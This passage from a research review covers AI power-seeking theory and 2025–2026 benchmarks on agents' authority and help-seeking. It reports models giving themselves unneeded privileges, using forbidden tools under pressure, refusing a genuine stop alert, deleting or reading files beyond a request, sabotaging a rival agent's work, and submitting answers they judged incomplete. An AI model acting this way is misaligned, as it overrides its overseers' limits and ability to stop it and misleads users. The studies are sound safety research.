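A wider permission fits the theorems' pattern if it adds new actions and leaves all the old ones available, including the option to ask. But the theorems apply to optimal policies in finite models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation. They conjecture that their main conclusions still hold in these cases.

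What an agent does not know matters a great deal for supervision. An optimal policy in a Markov decision process already accounts for every reward and transition, so the agent cannot learn anything from a supervisor's answer. An agent that does not know which files contain customer records can learn this from its supervisor, which gives it a reason to keep the supervisor involved that the theorems leave out.

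The proof also doesn't predict which reward function an agent will have, because it gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentive. They also construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

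Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem for nearly optimal policies. Clark describes two further extensions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covered a wider class of decision-makers, those whose behaviour a designer can redirect by changing a parameter. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered all the goals compatible with an agent's training and argued that an agent with one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. That result assumes that training produces an agent with a goal. A trained system might instead have a collection of habits, and a theorem about the best way to pursue a reward would then be little help in predicting what it does next.

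### How much the argument predicts

Critics accept that power is useful for many goals but doubt how much follows from this. Gallow, whose critique Clark summarises, considered an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that such desires bias the agent's choices without guaranteeing any of them. The agent was biased towards preserving its desires and keeping more choices for later, but not towards survival. Clark replies that an agent has a reason to keep running if its goal takes time to achieve, and that showing this requires no statistics about random desires. Clark concedes, though, that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size.

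This objection applies less to permissions than to survival, because the bias relevant to an approval rule is the one towards keeping more choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) raises a difficulty that affects permissions more directly, which is that options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's final goals. Permission to delete files is more useful than permission to send email for some tasks and less useful for others, so the general argument does not predict which an agent would prefer. Removing an approval rule is easier to rank if the agent can still ask for approval whenever it likes. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a coding assistant with access to one repository does not have.

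*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of power does not show how much of it an agent would pursue. Most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world. Most people would have poor odds of ruling the world, but they also find the prospect unappealing. An agent might likewise request standing permission to run tests but never try to disable its monitoring.

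The approval-rule formula gives the size of the incentive only when *c*, *v* and γ are known. The 200 in the file example comes from assumed values. A language model may have no explicit score from which to read these values, in which case researchers would have to infer them from its behaviour.

### Removing the incentive by design

Some designers try to build agents that have no reason to resist shutdown. An agent could be indifferent, valuing a run that ends now exactly as much as one that continues, but any small advantage to continuing would give it a reason to resist.

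Thornley's shutdown proposal, which Clark describes as the leading one in this literature, gives the agent incomplete preferences. For some pairs of outcomes, such an agent neither prefers one nor values them equally. If stopping early and stopping late are such a pair, adding a small bonus to one need not make the agent prefer it. Clark's argument assumes complete preferences, so it does not apply to such an agent.

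An agent with no preference about when its run ends could still score higher, within a run of any given length, if it had to ask fewer questions. A designer could address approval rules more directly by setting *c* to 0, so that asking a required question does not itself lower the agent's score. If the answers also never lowered its score, an agent free to ask would gain nothing from removing the rule. But it would also lose its incentive to avoid questions that waste the supervisor's time.

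### SysAdmin: power-seeking by AI system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether language models acquire more power than a task requires. Seven models acted as system administrators on a Linux machine in an isolated environment, with tasks such as configuring a server or managing user accounts. The models could finish these tasks without extra access, though it might have seemed useful. In one task, the model had to create a user called "auditor" who could only read the system's logs. A model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator access without a password would increase its own autonomy.

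Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Azarm and colleagues varied two features of the instructions:

- a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests;
- a warning that someone would review its approach for shortcuts.

They tested the models with neither feature, with each alone and with both. Ten runs per model in each of the four conditions produced 2,800 completed tasks.

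A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of the tasks, or 1.82 per cent, as power-seeking. The rate was 2.00 per cent with neither the threat nor the warning, 1.00 per cent with the threat alone, 2.14 per cent with the warning alone, and 2.14 per cent with both. Each condition had 700 tasks, so the lowest and highest rates differ by eight tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51 flags, and Azarm and colleagues used the reviewers' verdicts to correct the rates for each model.

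| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | "Increasing autonomy" score, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

The average score for increasing autonomy was 0.27 per cent. The judge could give an action part of a point, so this is not exactly a share of tasks. The category covered gaining unnecessary privileges, creating hidden ways back into the system and trying to escape the isolated environment.

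These figures may be too low. Azarm and colleagues tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary administrator commands where they were standard practice, so the autonomy score omits some minor cases of the behaviour it is meant to measure. The reviewers checked every flagged task but only a sample of the 2,749 others, and the correction assumes that the judge missed nothing. In a control test, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to seek power, but those cases were much more obvious than a quiet change to a permissions file.

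Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate probably overstates its power-seeking. It often started later tasks unasked, using their names in its instructions to guess what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. The work was still unauthorised, but it is weak evidence that the model used wider authority as a means to a goal.

Across all models, the rate was 8.7 per cent on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent on those that took five or fewer. The difference remained after Azarm and colleagues controlled for the task, although Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of it. If difficulty causes the behaviour, short and easy tests will understate how often it occurs in long tasks.

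SysAdmin did not test whether the burden of supervision leads agents to seek authority. The models replied in a fixed format with fields for a command, their reasoning and a signal that they had finished, but none for a question to a supervisor. Neither the threat nor the warning changed how burdensome it would be to ask.

### PropensityBench: more oversight, less oversight and offers of authority

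*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied what models were told about oversight. It gave twelve models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, a model could use a safe tool or a forbidden one, and its instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages telling it to finish the job.

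A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. The average was 18.6 per cent with no pressure and 46.9 per cent with the full series of messages. A model under pressure also had up to thirteen rounds in which to use the tool, so the messages were not the only difference between the two conditions.

Three of the six kinds of pressure concern oversight or authority. "Self-preservation" messages include a threat of closer supervision, which expands from none of the agent's actions to all of them. "Evaluation awareness" messages describe progressively weaker oversight, until reviewers look only at catastrophes and almost nobody would detect a risky action. "Power-seeking" messages promise the agent more influence, formal authority and access to information if it completes the task.

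| Model | Threat of closer oversight (self-preservation) | Looser oversight (evaluation awareness) | Offer of authority (power-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 45.3% | 48.2% | 42.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.7% | 55.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.7% | 77.4% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.7% | 11.8% | 7.2% |

Offers of authority had the lowest average of all six kinds of pressure, and financial pressure had the highest at 49.0 per cent. If these models had valued authority highly, we might expect the offers to have had more effect than threats to a company's revenue. But the gap is only about six points, and every kind of message also brought a deadline closer, so a model might have responded to the deadline and ignored the offer.

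Sehwag and colleagues never changed oversight alone. The self-preservation messages also threatened to replace the agent and cut its resources, and the evaluation-awareness messages also made the rules vaguer. GPT-4o's 20-point difference between these two conditions could therefore come from any of these changes. The safe tool was also broken, so a model that used the forbidden one may just have been trying to finish its job.

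The name of the forbidden tool often mattered more than the kind of pressure. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool that forced an increase in privileges to sound like an ordinary way of enabling log access, without changing its function or the warning. When forbidden tools across the benchmark had harmless-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. A model that uses such a tool to increase its privileges may not have recognised that it was gaining authority.

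### When models argue about authority

An agent could also try to change its authority by persuasion. During the SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the models a security alert that ordered them to abandon their task. The alert contained a code from their original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent. GPT-5.2 argued in one run that the message did not come from a trusted source and asked for a signed one, although no system for signing messages existed. Claude Opus 4.6 argued that someone had stolen the code and was impersonating its supervisor.

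These models disputed who had the right to stop them. The alert was genuine and carried the agreed code, so their mistaken caution left the supervisor unable to stop the work by message. If an attacker had forged the alert, their reasons would have been sensible and a supervisor would have wanted them to refuse. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking rates. The corrected range of 0 to 5.56 per cent therefore excludes the most frequent conflict over authority in the experiment.

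Refusing to stop is different from asking for wider permission. Neither SysAdmin nor PropensityBench counted requests for standing permission or arguments that a check was unnecessary, and neither varied how burdensome it was for the agent to ask a question. An experimenter could test the approval-rule formula by giving an agent the same tasks while varying that burden and telling it whether any new permission would last for one session or many. If the incentive affects behaviour, the agent should request standing permission more often as asking questions becomes more burdensome, and this increase should be larger when the permission lasts for many sessions.

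A model's answers about whether it wants more authority might not match its conduct. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99 per cent of cases, but under pressure they used them in almost half of the scenarios. Training could widen this gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that a system penalised whenever people notice it seeking power could learn to do so discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

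## How training sets the price of asking a human

The formulas for when an agent does better by acting without asking use a known number, *c*, for the burden of a question. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the training reward determines *c*, and designers can set its value without meaning to.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions in its above-average attempts more likely. Suppose a task doesn't say which file format to use, and a guess is right half the time. A successful attempt scores 1 and any other scores 0. If nobody answers questions during training, an attempt that stops to ask never finishes and scores 0, while guesses average 0.5. Training then makes guessing more likely, even though the reward includes no penalty for asking.

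If a simulated user answers correctly, an attempt that asks one question scores 1, or 0.9 if the scoring deducts 0.1 per question. With that deduction, asking scores higher on average than a guess that is right half the time, but lower than one that is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent trained entirely on complete instructions never gains from asking, however good the answers are, because asking can only lower its score.

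Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* that most tests of coding agents supply full instructions and score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asked about it.

### PACT's four cases

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put an explicit price on questions. Their simulated household robot helps simulated people over several days. Each hour it infers what a person is trying to do and what help they need, and it can ask about either before acting. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the robot's own inference was good enough to act on, with *c* as the fee for a question:

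| Robot's own inference | Reward for acting without asking | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −*c* |
| Wrong | −1 | 1 − *c* |

Correct unaided action earns the most, as He and colleagues intended. If *p* is the probability that the robot's inference is right, acting without asking earns 2*p* − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − *p* − *c*. Asking is better only when

*p* < (2 − *c*)/3.

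Even when the penalty for asking, *c*, is zero, the robot does best to stop asking once it is more than two-thirds sure. This is because a needless question earns −*c* instead of 1 − *c*, so the robot loses the credit for helping even though the person still gets the right help afterwards.

A different reward could keep that credit, so that asking always earned 1 − *c* when the person answered correctly. Asking would then be better whenever *p* was below 1 − *c*/2. The two rewards imply very different habits at the same fee:

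| Fee for a question | Robot stops asking above this confidence, PACT's reward | Same, if a needless question kept the credit for helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | never stops |
| 0.1 | 63% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |

Under PACT's reward, a robot that is 80 per cent sure and faces a penalty of 0.1 for asking earns 0.6 by acting and 0.1 by asking. If it kept the credit when it asked, asking would earn 0.9. The penalty is equally small in both cases, so a designer who looked only at it would miss that the robot earns more by acting in the first case and by asking in the second.

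He and colleagues also trained a version with a simpler rule, which gives one penalty for any question and another for any mistake the robot could have avoided by asking. If the penalty is 2 for a mistake and 0.1 for a question, this version should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 per cent, which matches the right-hand column. In the simulation, both versions had high task accuracy and asked fewer questions than the versions that asked most.

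Both also tended to ask often in the early days and less later. He and colleagues suggest that the robot could rely more on what it had already learned about the people it was helping. That would be a harmless rise in autonomy, since the robot would need fewer answers. But training also updated the robot at the end of each day, so the penalty for asking could also explain the decline, by discouraging some questions that were still useful.

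A measure that developers use to compare agents can also penalise asking questions. He and colleagues propose "clarification utility", which divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 70 per cent of the time without asking scores 0.70, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time but asks at every second step scores 0.90/1.5 = 0.60. A robot that is right more than half the time without asking cannot improve its score by asking at every step, however harmful its mistakes are. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure weights all questions equally.

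### Do agents know when to ask?

HiL-Bench tests whether coding agents ask for missing information they need. Annotators took 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One database task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can send questions to a language model playing a colleague, which reveals a fact only if asked about it specifically. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5 per cent of the time without this help, so guessing rarely worked.

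The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

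In a longer list of models, GPT-5.5 did much better on the software tasks, passing 32 per cent, but passed only 27 per cent of the database tasks.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, though each task had about four blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6, but only 36 per cent of its questions were about a blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not complete a task, then submitted an answer anyway.

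Trinh and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for finishing tasks and giving answers people like, since neither reward penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. The test scores alone cannot establish this, because the researchers could not vary how developers trained the models. They could, however, train a smaller model with a different reward and see whether it asked better questions.

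Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, earned 0.3 for each question aimed at an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered. In a task with four blockers, a successful question therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and asking raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above about 15 per cent. An agent that asks four successful questions earns 2.2, while one that asks nothing earns 0 even if all its guesses are right, because passing the task earns no points.

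Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks from one field and tested it on 30 others. It uncovered more blockers, asked better-targeted questions and passed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice what it could not work out alone.

The transfer shows that the model learned more than a list of facts to ask about in databases. But both fields used the same simulated colleague, so the model may partly have learned what kind of question that colleague would accept. Every task also had facts missing, so the tests could not measure whether the trained model would ask needless questions when a user's instructions were already complete.

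### Rewarding useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, did include clear requests. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about tables and passages, some of which are ambiguous. A user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for two years. The reward has three parts:

- a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer matches the correct one;
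- a score for each clarifying question, based on how much the user's reply increases a fixed copy of the model's confidence in the correct answer;
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

In CIGAsk, answering a clear request without asking a question earns no bonus. If *m* is the chance that a request is ambiguous, the bonus alone favours asking when *m* is above one-third. PACT's reward has the same threshold if its penalty for asking is zero. But the other two parts of CIGAsk's reward also increase when a question leads to a better answer.

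Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate example conversations that included clarifying questions. In their main test, which used questions about financial tables, it still asked for clarification on 0 per cent of the ambiguous requests. After reinforcement learning, the larger of their two models asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of them, and its average answer score rose from 0.581 to 0.795. When they removed the bonus and penalty, the model asked for clarification on far fewer ambiguous requests, which is good evidence that these incentives caused much of the change.

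The model asked a clarifying question on 26.0 per cent of clear requests. About 16 per cent of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test had the same mix, roughly 60 per cent of the conversations in which the model asked a question didn't need one. A user who had to answer these questions might prefer a higher penalty. Simply instructing a model to choose between asking and answering worked worse, with questions on 41.0 per cent of clear requests and only 32.9 per cent of ambiguous ones. Forcing a question every time gave the worst answers.

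In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to handle bookings, such as restaurants and trains, without including task completion in the reward. They rewarded the model for using the correct format, with one marked section for reasoning and another for a clarifying question, and for asking questions that a language model judged relevant, clear and specific. The trained model's success rate in booking conversations rose from 25.63 to 46.17 per cent, and Acikgoz and colleagues report that conversations did not become longer.

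In HiL-Bench and SpeakRL, rewarding good questions also improved the finished work. Both studies deliberately used tasks in which important information was missing or uncertain. Where information is rarely missing, the same reward would give an agent an incentive to look for things to ask about.

### Dearer questions do not reliably mean fewer questions

An agent's instructions can also state a penalty for asking for help. If a model weighs that penalty against the benefit of help, raising the penalty should make it ask less often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

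Each model saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could pick one of four answers or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point. The instructions stated the expert's accuracy, a fixed fee for consulting and a further charge for waiting, with 54 combinations of these values. You et al. separately measured how likely each model was to answer each question correctly, and used this to calculate when consulting the expert was the better choice.

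The highest penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. With that penalty, a model that asked the expert scored −0.5 at best, even when the expert was right, while a model that answered by itself scored at least 0, even when it was wrong. Asking was therefore always the worse choice, however accurate the model believed itself or the expert to be. The seven models still consulted the expert between 20.8 and 94.1 per cent of the time.

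Raising the waiting charge slightly, from 0 to 0.1, should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14 points. In five of the seven models, asking also rose when the instructions added only that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no charge, so mentioning a wait may have drawn the models' attention to the expert regardless of the charge.

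All seven models responded to their own uncertainty, asking more often about questions they were less likely to get right, but they largely ignored the quality of the help. When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent and help was free, asking should have increased by at least 42 points. The largest increase was 5.6 points, and four models asked slightly less.

You et al. found that the models could compare numbers but had trouble combining them. All seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the charge for asking the expert, they chose the better option only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 50 per cent. The models did much better when the instructions included each option's expected score. But when three of them were tested on real science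 questions, adding these scores made their own answers less accurate.

Not every model behaved this way. In a simpler comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 28 clearly asked more than 5 per cent of the time at the highest charge, where asking guaranteed a loss, and 16 of those asked more than half the time. The other 18 showed no clear sign of asking at that charge. You and colleagues also selected the seven models in the main study, excluding any that almost always or almost never asked when help was free.

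### A robot that has just failed

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) found a similar insensitivity in a task where mistakes were heavily penalised. In the simulation, a robot arm fails to find, lift or place an object. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a simulated person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, and a wrong one adds another 10. The simulated person names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15 per cent of the time and a wrong one 5 per cent.

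When an object slipped from the gripper, the two models that Pathak and Krishna studied most closely diagnosed the cause correctly about 32 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, acting alone incurs an average penalty of 7.8 units. Asking incurs 2.5 units plus a penalty for the question itself. A model should therefore ask whenever the question penalty is below about 5.3 units and act alone when it is higher.

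Pathak and Krishna set the penalty for asking a human at 1, 3, 6 and 10 and told six open models the penalty. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every penalty. InternVL3 asked between 77 and 97 per cent of the time, though its rate should have dropped to zero as the penalty rose. Llama-3.2 asked only 19 to 29 per cent of the time at every penalty, so it lost the most when the penalty was low, up to 5.05 units per failure. Cosmos-Reason2 did not respond to the penalty either, but it asked 89 per cent of the time when the instructions listed the penalties and 11 per cent when they gave a rule for using them. The rule was to ask when its confidence was low, and it always stated a confidence of 100.

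Each kind of failure had only 35 or 36 test cases, but the gap between asking every time and never asking is too large to be chance. The models were fairly small, and Pathak and Krishna leave the leading commercial ones to future work. A low rate of asking is weak evidence that a model is responding to supervision cost. Someone who saw only the expensive cases might have concluded that Llama-3.2 was saving the person's time.

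Both studies suggest that a program outside the model could decide when to ask. In a separate test, You and colleagues applied a simple rule to eight models' answers, consulting the expert whenever the expert's accuracy minus the charge was higher than the model's chance of being right. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used one average accuracy figure for each model did about as well.

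### Learning a habit without learning the price

You et al. then trained three of their models on the choice between answering and consulting. They measured "regret", the number of points lost by choosing the worse option. On new questions, at prices within the range used in training, training reduced regret by 59 to 87 per cent. Each model's regret was at least 0.100 points per question before training and at most 0.041 afterwards.

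Two control experiments with one model, Qwen3-4B, suggest that learning to weigh the price explains only part of the gain. In one control, the waiting charge never changed during training. In the other, You and colleagues shuffled the stated prices, so that the prices the model read no longer matched the ones that determined its reward. These controls still reduced regret by 51 and 56 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the full method. A model could therefore achieve over half of the improvement just by learning a better general habit.

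The trained models also became less consistent. You and colleagues grouped together offers of help that looked different but were worth the same, such as a better expert at a higher price. The models gave mixed decisions in 5 to 10 per cent of these groups before training and in 11 to 31 per cent afterwards. When waiting charges went above the range used in training, two models still improved, but the third did worse than before.

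For supervised agents, the penalty for asking a human matters more when it is part of the training reward than when it is stated in the instructions. Telling an agent that its supervisor's time is precious may lead it to ask fewer questions, more questions or the same number. Rewarding unaided success during training may produce an agent that rarely asks, and that habit can persist even in a job where asking is easy and mistakes are serious.

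### From one choice to a long task

The help-seeking study by You and colleagues used a single decision, with the option to consult an expert printed beside the answers. The models' reasoning mode was turned off, so they had no room to work out the consequences of asking before they chose. An agent that can reason at length might weigh those consequences more sensibly. But an agent at work also has to notice that there is something to ask about. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions but no access to the database, it uncovered 11 per cent of the blockers, compared with 61 per cent when it had access, because most gaps became apparent only during the work. The trade-off also changes over a long task, as each interruption uses up more of the supervisor's patience and each unasked question can spoil more of the later work.

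All of these experiments concern questions that seek information. When an agent asks for permission, it may already know how to finish the job and need only the right to continue. Under HiL-Bench's training reward, "May I delete these files?" would count as an irrelevant question and lose 0.1, because it does not seek a missing fact. An agent trained this way could become better at asking what its supervisor wants but worse at asking for permission. To prevent that, designers would have to include tasks in which the agent needs approval, the supervisor sometimes refuses, and going ahead without permission loses points even when the work succeeds.

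## How often AI agents exceed the authority they were given

An agent that learned in training to finish tasks without asking may exceed its authority once deployed. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often agents do this, and the rates range from 0% to 100% of runs. The rates depend on both the model and the test. In some tests the agent isn't told its limits, while in others it knows them but either can't finish the task without crossing them or gains by crossing them.

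### Everyday requests with unstated limits

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests with no malicious content. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest.

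Qu and colleagues' benchmark, Overeager-Gen, has 500 such scenarios. It counts a run as overeager if the agent changes something outside the request or reads sensitive files that the request gave it no reason to open. They first tested each scenario with scripted cautious and reckless behaviour, and kept it only if an agent could finish the task without overstepping and the reckless script broke more limits than the cautious one.

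About 7,500 tests covered four products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands) with six underlying models. The rate at which agents exceeded their authority ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent across combinations of product and model, with an average of 10.8 per cent. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by automatic rules were false alarms, all from one type of scenario, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

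*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. Four models, each running in three agent programs, overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model and program. The overall rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because every task was based on a known failure.

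On average, agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent) as at low effort (19.3 per cent). In matched tasks, the rate was also similar whether the action would do direct harm (17.9 per cent) or not (20.8 per cent).

The highest rates of overreach on office tasks come from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 648 tasks designed so that extra access would be useful but is unnecessary. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact's record, but can also open private customer history and a manager's mailbox. The benchmark counts four kinds of overreach: using data beyond the task's limits, using tools beyond those limits, widening the task, and continuing after it should have ended. The limits come largely from professional norms and the rules of the simulated workplace.

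Of the 13 models tested, the six that completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks exceeded their authority in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, most often by collecting too much data. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent, but it completed just 27 per cent of the tasks. A low rate can therefore mean that an agent did very little. Cao and colleagues saw the same thing when they put one Qwen model in a program that separates planning from execution. The model overstepped in 8 per cent of runs, down from 61, but the share of runs within the limits that completed the task also fell, from 94 to 23 per cent.

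Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and do not offer its rates as estimates for normal use. They kept a task only if two models overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs between them. This selection may partly explain why one of those two models had the highest rate of overstepping among the 13 tested. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found a workable permitted route in only 14. Still, for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models completed the task without overstepping, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

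### What happens when the prompt states the limits

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 scenarios, differing only in a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code ran both versions with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, limits stated | Overeager runs, statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
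| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Nothing else changed between the versions, so this is good evidence that agents overstep more when they have to work out the limits themselves. The size of the effect is much less certain. Across the 500 scenarios, where the wording, the number of files and other features also varied, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement fell from 21.1 per cent to 6.6 per cent on a repeat of the 76 scenarios.

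AI agents sometimes exceed limits that have been clearly stated. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 simulated penetration tests, in which a client asks for an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. The client's instructions name systems, accounts or actions that are off limits. The agent's task is to retrieve a secret code that it can reach only by breaking those instructions, so any agent that submits the code has overstepped. The correct response is to stop without retrieving it.

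The models handed in the code in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of trials. These are minimum violation rates, because an agent can cross a limit and still fail to find the code. Caldwell and colleagues had another language model read the remaining trials, and it flagged 331 violations beyond the 227 verified ones. Together these make up 39 per cent of the 1,440 trials with limits. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

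| Model | Found the code when nothing was off limits | Verified violations | Verified and flagged violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because an expert who checked 50 of the flagged trials agreed with 36 of the flags and found no violations in 50 trials that the judge had cleared. Even so, Opus 4.8 was the more capable attacker of the two Claude models and overstepped less than half as often as the other, so the link that Cao and colleagues found between capability and overreach does not always hold.

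Across the models, agents exceeded their authority at similar rates whether their instructions were a casual message or a formal brief with numbered rules. In 46 trials, the agent obtained the code by forbidden means but never handed it in. Caldwell and colleagues often saw such an agent recognise that it had gone too far and then look for a permitted route, so it apparently understood the limit but applied it too late.

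ScopeBench measures how often agents exceed their authority when they would otherwise fail the task. Caldwell and colleagues expect agents to do this less often when they also have a permitted way to succeed.

### A visible option, a rival and a stated payoff

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) varied the agent's reasons to overstep while keeping its task and technical permissions the same. In the main experiment, two copies of a model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. A written record assigns one release to each agent, but the software lets either agent interfere with the other's. A simple program uses the logs to detect "crossings", which are actions that change the other agent's work.

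Kanchi changed three things:

- whether an agent's reward depends only on its own release or on its lead over the other agent;
- whether the agent's list of possible actions includes one that affects the other release;
- whether the text states the consequence of that action.

The competitive reward is

50 + (own score − other agent's score)/2.

An agent that scores 0 while its rival scores 100 receives 0. If it ruins the rival's release, both score 0 and it receives 50, even though its own release is no closer to completion.

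The table shows how many runs out of 52 included a crossing. Each "not listed" row combines two groups of 52 runs, one with the consequence stated and one without.

| Reward depends on | Action against the other release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own release | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own release | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own release | Listed, consequence stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
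| Lead over the other agent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead over the other agent | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Lead over the other agent | Listed, consequence stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No model exceeded its authority unless the action for doing so appeared in its list, even though the tool for it was always available. When the action was listed, competition increased the number of violations, but only Sonnet 4.5's increase was statistically significant. When the consequence was stated too, violations rose clearly in all three models. A few then occurred even when the agents were not competing, so competition was not strictly necessary for the behaviour.

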